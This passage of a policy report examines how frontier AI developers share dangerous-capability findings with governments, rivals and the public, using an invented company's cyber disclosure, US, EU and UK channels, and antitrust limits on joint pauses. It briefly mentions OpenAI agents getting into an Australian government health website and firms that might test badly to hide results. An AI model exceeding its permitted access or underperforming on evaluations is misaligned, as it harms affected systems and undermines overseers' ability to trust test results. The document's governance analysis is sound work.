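- how the company will monitor the model during training
- where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them
- how the company will protect them
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

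A government could use some of these items to check others. More computing power and data should generally produce a more capable model, so a company that reported a very large training run but expected only modest abilities would need to explain the mismatch. The dates would also help a government institute have testers ready.

Belfield would make this information public unless doing so would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. In those cases, only trusted recipients, such as the company's home government, would receive it. For several items, he leaves that choice open. Publishing the dates would help schools and job centres prepare for a new model, but would also help rivals time their own releases. The public would learn only whether security was good enough, while the government would get the details. Belfield sees little reason to hide who will test the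 model, because companies already publish this after training.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report throughout a model's life. Only governments would learn how a company builds and uses its models, including their architecture, training data and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. Reports to other developers could leave out the company's name, but governments would know who had sent them.

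This division protects commercial secrets better than it prevents misuse. In biology, a list of the papers in a model's training data would go only to governments, but evidence that the model can explain how to acquire a dangerous pathogen would also go to rivals and outside experts. Kolt and colleagues require the experts to have very good security and would let companies withhold such evidence from some parts of government. But a regime has to judge separately how much information would help an attacker and how much it would help a competitor.

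In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose that a developer, hired tester or independent researcher who discovers a dangerous ability in an AI model would report it to a government coordinator. They borrow the idea from cybersecurity, where researchers report a software flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before attackers hear of it. The coordinator would pass serious cases to "defenders", which might be agencies responsible for health or cybersecurity, other AI companies, or firms that make synthetic DNA. They estimate that a coordinator with 15 staff could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million.

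Each report would identify the model and its developer, list the relevant tests and their results, and describe the safeguards and the computing power used for training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which thieves could use to build a competing system. Kolt and colleagues would give governments these details. O'Brien and colleagues seem right to leave them out of urgent warnings, because an agency can prepare for a new kind of cyberattack without knowing how the company trained the model. But a regulator trying to predict what the next model will do may need more information.

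In their cyber example, a developer finds partway through training that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirms the result, and government agencies then work with the developer to find and fix such flaws. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model but does little damage with it. This story is optimistic, because many operators are slow to install fixes and a rival might catch up in much less than a year.

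The idea of a central coordinator has remained popular. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* would give the job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes several proposals for stronger channels between government and industry after Anthropic's release of Mythos.

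### Reporting tiers and sharing labels

Reports on biological tests need particular care, because details meant to show how dangerous a model is could also tell readers what to try. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the contents of these reports into three tiers.

Suppose a company runs a trial to test whether its model helps novices plan work with a dangerous virus. In the public tier, it would normally publish the research question, the participants' background, the model's name, the main result and the study's limitations. It could give an example question with the name of the virus removed. It would share the full attack scenario and detailed methods only with trusted networks, which can include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. The private tier covers training data, private test data and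 specific ways to exploit the model. This information would go only to those who need it to act, such as the developer, the tester or national security officials.

The results can change the tier. If the trial showed that a model was unusually easy to misuse, the company might withhold the model's name. It could share the details more widely once it had fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months.

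Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted companies to publish techniques that bring out more of a model's ability, such as extra tools or further training. The experts did not reach a consensus, so the Forum put these techniques in the trusted tier. As a compromise, a company could publish how many hours its testers had spent on the techniques without describing them.

The tiers do not fit easily with the Forum's own agreement, which it announced ten days later. Under a strict reading of the tiers, a developer would tell rival companies about a specific jailbreak only after fixing it, but jailbreaks are among the things members share under the agreement. The tiers and the agreement are compatible if a rival whose model may have the same weakness counts as someone who needs to know.

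Cybersecurity teams also control what happens after a message arrives. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the sender attaches one of these labels:

- RED: only the individuals who received the message may see it.
- AMBER: they may pass it to people in their organisation and its clients who need to know. With AMBER+STRICT, it must stay inside the organisation.
- GREEN: they may share it with the wider security community but not publish it.
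- CLEAR: anyone may share it.

AI companies could use the tiers to choose who receives information first and the labels to limit where it goes next. But the labels rely on trust. O'Brien and colleagues contrast them with stricter American categories, such as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, which is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

### Who should receive what

The table combines these proposals into one possible set of rules. The entries for foreign governments are more speculative, because the proposals mainly concern a company's own government.

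| Information | Public | Peer companies | Own government | Foreign governments | Reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model has reached an agreed level | At release, or once defenders have prepared | Within days | At once | Soon afterwards, through the developer's government | Early publicity could attract attackers and reveal product plans |
| Test methods and scores | Summary | Everything except secret questions | Everything | Same as peers, if they can protect it | Questions may be hazardous, or may leak into training data |
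| Tools and prompts that brought out the ability | General description | Enough to test their own models | Everything | Enough for partner institutes to run tests | Attackers could copy them |
| A way round a model's safeguards | After a fix | If their models may share the weakness | Yes | If people there use the model | Anyone who knows it can use it until the company fixes it |
| An unreported flaw in another company's software | After a fix | Only if they use the software | The cybersecurity agency | Before a fix only to protect critical systems | Criminals or spies could exploit it |
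| Attempts to steal or manipulate a model | Later, in outline | Yes | Yes | If they can help stop the attackers | Attackers would learn what the company had noticed |
| Training dates and computing power | Rough figures at most | No | Yes | No | Rivals could time their releases, and competition law may forbid the exchange |
| Architecture and training methods | No | No | Only to answer a specific question | No | Rivals or thieves could copy them |

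### A worked disclosure

Alder, an invented company, is two-thirds of the way through training a model when it runs a scheduled cyber test. Developers have agreed to notify one another when a model reaches a 20 per cent success rate at step 3 of the cyber chain, turning a software flaw into a working attack. Alder's model succeeds in 31 per cent of attempts with a debugging tool and 12 per cent without it. A month earlier, its success rate with the tool was 9 per cent. During the test, the model also finds an unreported flaw in a widely used file-transfer program.

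| When | Recipient | What they receive | What the sender leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Alder's government institute | The level reached, the model version, both scores, who can use the model and how Alder is protecting it | Training methods, full test records |
| Day 1 | The maker of the file-transfer program and the national cybersecurity agency | The flaw and how to reproduce it | The model's name and scores |
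| Day 3 | Peer companies, through the Forum | The level reached, the test version, both scores and the type of debugging tool, marked AMBER+STRICT | The flaw, the exact prompts, the stage of training and the release date |
| Day 14 | Alder's government institute | The full test report and records, and access to the model so that the institute can repeat some tasks | Architecture, training data and training methods |
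| Day 21 | Partner institutes abroad, from Alder's government | The level reached, the test version and whether the government confirmed the result | Alder's name, the exact prompts, and the flaw if nobody has fixed it |
| At release | The public | The level reached, the kind of test, the main result and its limitations, and the safeguards | The exact prompts, secret questions and unfixed weaknesses |

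Alder spends day 2 repeating the test to avoid alarming its competitors over a faulty result. It still notifies them before the institute finishes checking, because their models may already have the same ability.

The most useful detail for peers is the difference between the two scores. A company that had tested its own model without a debugging tool would know to repeat the test with one. Mentioning the tool reveals little, because programmers use such tools every day, but an attacker could use the exact prompts on a similar model.

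Alder could ask the Forum to remove its name from the notice. As Kolt and colleagues point out, others may still be able to identify a report's sender from the tests it describes. The Forum has only six members, so this would often be easy. A peer with questions about an anonymous notice would also have to send them through the Forum.

Under this agreement, Alder can continue training, but a score that has more than tripled in a month is a good reason to test more often. If the model later reaches step 4, which is spreading through a network undetected, Alder must send another notice and add safeguards before release.

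The public entry has a gap, because Alder might use the model internally without ever releasing it. Companies already run their most capable models internally for weeks before release, according to the IAPS summary of its report *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. A regime should therefore also set a deadline for the public summary that applies even if the model is still only used internally.

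### How much detail to give

If Alder told its peers only that its model had reached step 3, both attackers and peers would learn almost nothing. If it sent the full test records, the peers could reproduce the result, but they would also receive dozens of working attacks. A sensible rule is to give each recipient just enough detail to act. A peer needs to know how to test its own model, a government needs to know whom to warn, and the public needs to know whether the company is following its framework.

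Recipients often need more detail to check a claim than to act on it, most obviously when a company says that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Some of the experts the Forum consulted want more openness about such claims so that outsiders can look for mistakes. Negative results also usually give attackers less useful information than positive ones. When a model does cross a threshold, the company may publish little more than the overall risk level. The public would then know least about the most dangerous models. A government institute could partly make up for this by reading the full report and publishing whether it agreed with the company's conclusion.

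Sharing safety information can also reveal commercial secrets. If a model's biological ability came from a particular set of papers, other developers would benefit from knowing which ones to exclude from training, but naming them would reveal part of the company's training data and might help someone build a dangerous model. The Forum suggests that a company could instead publish that it had excluded a whole subject, such as virology.

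Some details become safer to share over time. A software flaw matters much less once most users have installed a fix, so Alder could eventually publish the attack. Nobody can fix a pathogen in the same way, and instructions for making one could remain dangerous for decades. An automatic release date therefore suits cyber findings much better than biological ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide what to disclose after tests of unreleased models exposed mathematical weaknesses in some encryption methods. In a joint statement reported in ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, they said they had promptly told the US government and were consulting it about what to publish and when. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They had already said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders could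 not judge that claim without the details.

That week, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers, citing recent progress in cryptography and mathematics. Operators can follow that advice without knowing the weaknesses, so a warning can be useful even when it leaves out the dangerous details. But banks and governments elsewhere rely on encryption too. If companies warned only their own government, everyone else would have to wait for that government to pass the warning on.

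## Channels between companies and their own government

On day 1, Alder told its government institute that an unreleased model had reached an agreed level. No current law clearly requires such a notice. Companies give governments a good deal of safety information, but mostly around a model's release or after an incident. Whether governments can use it to compare companies depends on its content and format, whether companies have to send it, and who may see it.

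### Federal testing in the United States

CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Because CAISI can examine models directly and doesn't have to rely on companies' reports, it could test and grade all five companies' models in the same way.

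The public sees little of this work. Amazon and Meta, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, were not among the five companies, and they do not have to join. House Science Committee Republicans (2026) have drafted a bill that would write a process for such agreements into law but keep them voluntary.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 brought in more federal bodies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA must develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

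This comes close to harmonisation for one risk, because a single threshold would be based on a single set of tests. But companies take part voluntarily, and only people with security clearance can see the tests. A foreign government told that a model was "covered" would not know what the model could do.

The US government has also planned a channel for information about attacks. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would pass warnings about AI security threats to operators of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the centre had begun work by December 2026. The *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a House subcommittee in June, describes the existing channels and mentions the older centres that serve particular industries, but not one for AI. According to Latham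 & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the June order also provides for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The clearinghouse might do part of the same job as the planned centre. Neither body would help much with comparing thresholds, because a warning about an attack rarely shows how capable each company's model is.

Meserole asks policymakers to strengthen the existing channels before creating new ones. He also wants clear rules on when the government may have to publish information that companies gave it voluntarily. That request seems reasonable, because a company that cannot tell whether a journalist could obtain its report has a reason to put less in it.

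### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates for some of the promises. Reuters reported these milestones from a White House statement:

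- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They will also announce a process for ensuring that models do not enter digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for these controls. They will also aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance with the Accord.

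None of these milestones requires a company to send the government anything. It is also unclear whether the companies will share one set of minimum standards. If each writes its own, all six could meet every deadline and still be as hard to compare as before. The administration could easily improve this by asking all the auditors to use the same report template and send a copy of each report to CAISI.

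### State laws on frameworks and reports

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and take measures to reduce them. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

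SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its risk assessment. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The confidential summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They can cover models that the public does not yet know about, but a quarterly summary could arrive too late for a model that improves as quickly as Alder's.

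New York's final text follows California's closely, though its legislators removed whistleblower protections. CSIS reports that Illinois requires developers to use outside evaluators, whereas California and New York only ask them to disclose whether they did. Earlier versions of both states' bills included a similar requirement, but legislators dropped it amid industry opposition.

The state laws don't specify a common threshold or test, so officials can compare the wording of the frameworks but not measure the results on the same scale.

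Outsiders also have difficulty knowing which companies the laws cover. CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as of May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI. The real number is probably higher, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used.

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, Random Lengths News reports. Newsom had recently signed two laws that would help with the testing. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry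 of AI auditors.

The recommendations are not law. They would set a common minimum for every large developer doing business in California only if the baseline named both a test and a level at which companies must act.

### Model reports in the European Union

The EU receives more detailed documents than the American states do. Companies that sign its Code of Practice send two documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The first is the company's unredacted framework, which the company sends within five business days of adopting it.

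The second is a model report, in which the company shows how it applied its framework to a particular model. The company describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, includes any reports from outside evaluators, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It normally submits the report by the time it puts the model on the European market. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

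Because every model report covers the same topics, officials can find the equivalent passage in each one. However, each signatory still defines its own risk tiers, so the passages may describe results on different scales. The AI Office could reduce this problem by asking every signatory to fill in the same test report, like the one for Heron.

The Code is voluntary and helps companies meet their mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act, and its documents need not follow the Code's outline.

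### Voluntary access in the United Kingdom

UK AISI depends on developers' consent, since no British law requires them to give it a model or a safety report. It has still produced some of the most comparable results available, because it runs the tests itself. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack more often than GPT-5.5 did, and a government can learn more about the difference between the two models from that result than from Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks.

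That result does not show which model is more dangerous. Meserole points out that GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate per token on a range of UK AISI's tasks. An attacker with a small budget might therefore get more from GPT-5.5, while one who could afford long attempts might prefer Mythos Preview.

A developer can refuse access to a particular model or grant it too late for thorough testing, and its own government may also block access. In June 2026, according to CSIS, a US export-control directive blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A similar directive could shut out a foreign institute even if the developer wanted its help.

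### Which channels allow comparison

| Channel | What the government receives | Format | Compulsory? | Who may see it | Can it compare companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Access to models before release | CAISI's own tests | No | CAISI and the developer; little is public | Yes, for the five companies |
| June 2026 executive order | Access for up to 30 days before release | Classified cyber tests | No | People with security clearance | Yes, but only for cyber |
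| White House Accord | Nothing under the December milestones | None | No | The company and its auditor | No |
| State laws | Frameworks and, in California, summaries of internal risks | Set topics, but no common test | Yes | The public; only officials see the summaries | Only their wording |
| EU Code | Frameworks and model reports | Set topics, but each company's own tiers | For signatories, as one way to comply with the AI Act | The AI Office; the public may get summaries | Partly |
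| UK AISI access | Access to models | UK AISI's own tests | No | UK AISI and the developer; some results are public | Yes, for models it receives |

The best channels for comparison are voluntary, while the compulsory ones mostly produce documents that officials cannot compare on a common scale. A law could combine their strengths by requiring large developers to submit their models to an institute that already gives every model the same tests. The institute would need enough staff to avoid delaying releases, and developers would have to help it bring out each model's full abilities during testing.

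### One report for several authorities

Companies could already reuse much of what they write. CSIS finds that American and international rules repeatedly require the same four things: a safety framework, publication of that framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, addresses both Californian and European requirements in one document.

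The rules differ more in what they cover. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, and the AI Office can also designate smaller models. The EU's Code covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American laws leave out. All three states define catastrophes as mass casualties or very costly damage, while the EU also counts harms such as serious disruption of infrastructure. The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ.

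These differences do not prevent authorities from sharing a form. Suppose Alder finishes training its model and releases it in the EU and all three states. It could send every authority a common core with four parts:

- the version of the model and who can use it
- the level it reached for each danger in the shared taxonomy, with the test reports
- the safeguards and the results of testing them
- the decision to release it and the main reasons

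Alder would then add an annex for each authority's other requirements. The EU annex would cover manipulation and the full case for accepting the remaining risk. The California annex would cover internal use, and the Illinois annex would cover the outside evaluator's findings. Classified results would go separately to federal agencies.

The main benefit of the common core would be consistency, though it would also save Alder some work. With separate forms, one authority might see only the score Alder's model achieved with a debugging tool, and another only the much lower score without it. With a common core, all of them would see both scores and know which version of the model Alder had tested. The core would describe what the model can do, and each authority could still apply its own definition of catastrophe when judging whether that was acceptable.

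A shared report could also make companies less open. If Alder knew every authority would receive the same document, it might leave out anything it did not trust the least secure authority to protect. Dangerous details should therefore stay in restricted annexes. The authorities would also have to agree on when to update the core, since California expects summaries every three months and the EU expects updates every six months.

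SB 53 lets California designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply by following the federal rule. Legislators could extend this approach to regular reports once a suitable federal form exists.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would give most of this information to one office. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports and annual audits and set minimum requirements for frameworks. Under an earlier draft, companies would have reported accidents to CAISI, as the Washington Examiner explained in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

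The July bill would come closer than current law to requiring Alder's day-1 notice. It would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. But reaching step 3 of the cyber chain might not count as a catastrophic risk. The bill covers only foreseeable and material risks of an incident on roughly the scale set in California's law, and a company could decide that its safeguards made such an incident too unlikely to report. Requiring companies to report when a model reaches each agreed capability level would leave less room for that judgement.

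The bill would also have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary under which stricter state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

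The House sent the original bill to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), but has not passed it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump could veto a new version. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

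### One federal recipient or several

If companies reported to a single federal office, it could compare every American developer, whereas a state might see only part of the evidence. The federal office could also check the reports against classified information, and fewer offices would hold details that could help attackers. Companies would not have to prepare different reports for a growing number of states. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues for one national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

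His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate is weak evidence here because it rests on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and concerns state AI laws in general, while the frontier safety laws apply to only a few very large companies.

The best argument for having several recipients is that any one office can fail. It might overlook a warning, lose its experts or change its priorities after an election. The Trump administration has generally opposed state AI laws. In February 2026, it wrote to Utah's Senate leader opposing a bill that would have sent reports of safety incidents to a state office, and the bill later failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration's own testing channels remain voluntary, so if Congress had already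 made the federal government the only recipient, companies might have had no duty to report to anyone.

States can also try rules that Congress is not ready to adopt. Illinois's experience will show whether compulsory outside evaluation works, and California's may do the same for state standards. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the panel that a proposed three-year limit on state laws would be too long because AI changes so quickly. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Most of the dangers that company frameworks address are of that kind, so his position supports a strong federal role in managing them.

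A company can write one report for several authorities. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly reflected this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports sent to the Under Secretary. The best arrangement is probably a single federal form, with states receiving copies of the common core and only federal specialists seeing the most dangerous details. States could then act if the federal office did not, without each needing its own laboratory.

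Trahan's revision makes a common form more important, because stricter state laws would survive, so companies could still face several sets of duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law was "more protective". A state law that required more frequent reports but no independent audit, for example, would be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Developers could start using a common form before Congress settles this, since the state laws already let them choose much of the format.

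## Getting firms to share, and to share truthfully

Lawyers for Alder, the invented company that told its rivals and its government about a model's hacking ability, might have advised against sharing the information. Competitors who exchange information can face a competition lawsuit. A rival might learn trade secrets from the notice, an injured person could use it as evidence against Alder, and a journalist might obtain it from the government through a public-records request. Alder's managers might also worry that competitors would learn from it how far ahead the company was. US law deals with some of these worries much better than others.

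### Exchanging test results and agreeing to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that testing one another's models and sharing incident reports probably raise no serious concern, and that courts would probably uphold most such projects under the rule of reason if someone challenged them.

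An agreement to slow development is much riskier. Suppose Alder and a rival run the same cyber test and swap scores. Each company still decides for itself what to do next, and customers lose nothing. If they also agree that neither will release a model scoring above 20 per cent until both have better safeguards, customers will get a product later than they would have under competition. A court could call that a restriction on output. The law firm Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court saw as purely such a restriction.

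The risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. Felstead compares four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
- The companies sign a contract to pause together. A court could well treat this as illegal per se.
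- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one company's model fails. This may still work like a joint restriction, although objective tests and an independent auditor would help the companies argue for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not break competition law.

A common minimum could therefore include a shared test and a duty to notify others, which are fairly safe legally, but a promise between companies to halt development at some level is not. Each company could instead write the halt into its own framework independently. That would reduce the legal risk, but it would also remove much of the benefit for a company like Anthropic, which wants assurance that its rivals will stop too. A legal requirement would provide that assurance.

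Exchanging information can also break the law if it reveals commercial plans. Felstead cites projected release dates and pricing plans, and notes that a competitor with access to an unreleased model might infer some of these. Alder was wise to leave the release date out of its notice.

Companies have shared some information despite competition law. They signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's public models. But Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of investigation can deter companies from sharing, especially from working together on unreleased models, where an early warning would be most useful.

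### Limits of the joint-research law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already gives joint research some antitrust protection. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can limit damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. They may recover their legal fees if they win.

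Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover companies that design tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. However, it protects people "making or performing a contract", so an informal warning between safety teams might not qualify. It also excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or distributes its products, so it probably wouldn't cover a joint pause. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

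Companies also lack up-to-date official guidance. In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but they withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines would not have helped leading AI developers much, since one of their "safety zones" covered only companies with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less. The agencies consulted on new guidance in 2026, and ITIF asked for safe harbours to give businesses more certainty in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). A company can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a proposed project. Neither guidance nor a favourable reply would stop a private plaintiff from suing.

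### The lawsuit against four developers

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so made the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers across the country.

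Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on a single day. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him within hours. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

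This evidence looks thin. The plaintiffs need to prove an agreement, and executives who praise an essay have not obviously agreed on what their companies will do. Private messages settling the details would make the case much stronger. The plaintiffs also say they do not object when a company slows down on its own or asks the government for regulation or an exemption. Their complaint, as reported, concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of test results, so even a victory would not necessarily threaten a sharing scheme. But a cautious lawyer might still tell a company to avoid any safety meeting that a plaintiff could later describe as part of a plan to slow down.

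Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, writing that the government could mediate between the companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Both positions are reasonable, because companies can let in outside evaluators or exchange test results now, but would need much more legal protection before agreeing on limits to training.

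The White House Accord that followed on 29 September probably gives them no such protection. Obeying a law is a defence, but the Accord is voluntary. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord creates no federal requirement and puts no agency in charge of compliance. President Trump's support might make the Justice Department less likely to object to what the signatories do under the Accord, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can also bring competition cases. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so they may need legal protection more than before.

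### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets companies exchange defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as details of a software flaw or signs of an attack. These exchanges do not violate federal competition law. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing, exempts what they give the federal government from freedom-of-information requests, and preserves their trade-secret rights in that information.

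The Act would cover only part of what AI companies need to share. Alder's report of an unreported flaw in a file-transfer program clearly qualifies. A jailbreak might qualify if attackers could use it against a computer system. Alder's score for turning flaws into attacks is more doubtful, because it describes a model's general ability rather than a particular threat. The result of a biology trial falls outside the Act.

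The Act has also become unreliable. It lapsed briefly during the autumn 2025 government shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress then revived it, but has extended it only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's annual defence bill would keep the Act in force through 2035 and add a definition of AI. As of early November, the Senate had not begun debating its version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long-term extension over free-speech concerns.

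This uncertainty already affects AI. The Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, relies on the Act's protections, according to business groups that lobbied for the extension. A company deciding in October whether to join could not know if those protections would last until the new year.

The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI. It would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model, but the Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the idea. The draft would clearly cover test results, including those in biology, but an agreement to pause is hard to describe as an exchange of information. Keeping the agencies' power to intervene seems wise, because companies could connect almost any conversation about their products to some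 risk.

### Secrets, lawsuits and lost advantage

A company can usually share a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection, because US law requires only that the owner take reasonable measures to keep it secret. But these agreements are hard to enforce, so leaving out training methods, as Alder did, is a more dependable way to protect them.

Liability is harder to deal with. Alder's notice proves that the company knew about the model's hacking ability by a particular date. If someone later uses the model in an attack, the victims could cite the notice to argue that Alder should have done more. Even the 2015 Act would not help much, because it protects the sharing, not the conduct that led to the damage.

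One solution is a "limited use" rule, which lets an authority use a company's report to respond to a danger but not to punish the company. Australia has considered similar protections. After OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website, an official review recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted the recommendation, but the plan for mandatory AI safety rules that it announced the same day, 10 November 2026, does not mention limited-use protection, as the law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Any such rule should cover only the report and not the underlying conduct, so that a company can't escape punishment for misconduct by reporting it.

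The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a journalist could not automatically obtain a company's safety report. But officials and courts decide case by case what the exemption covers, and states have their own records laws. A clear exemption for the technical details would remove this uncertainty. The government could still publish a summary of the main result.

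Confidentiality rules cannot protect a company's lead over the rivals it shares information with. When Alder tells its rivals that a debugging tool more than doubled its model's score, it saves them weeks of work, and they may give nothing back. Kolt and colleagues would deal with free riders by sending reports only to developers that contribute their own. This gives a company that is far ahead less reason to take part, because it has little to learn from its rivals. The only complete remedy is probably to require every developer to report, so that none gains by staying silent. But a company required to report a result it would rather hide has a reason to test badly or describe the result vaguely.

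### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

The companies' record on earlier promises is mixed and hard to check. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that 16 companies made from 2023 onwards. They split these into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked.

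Companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places overall.

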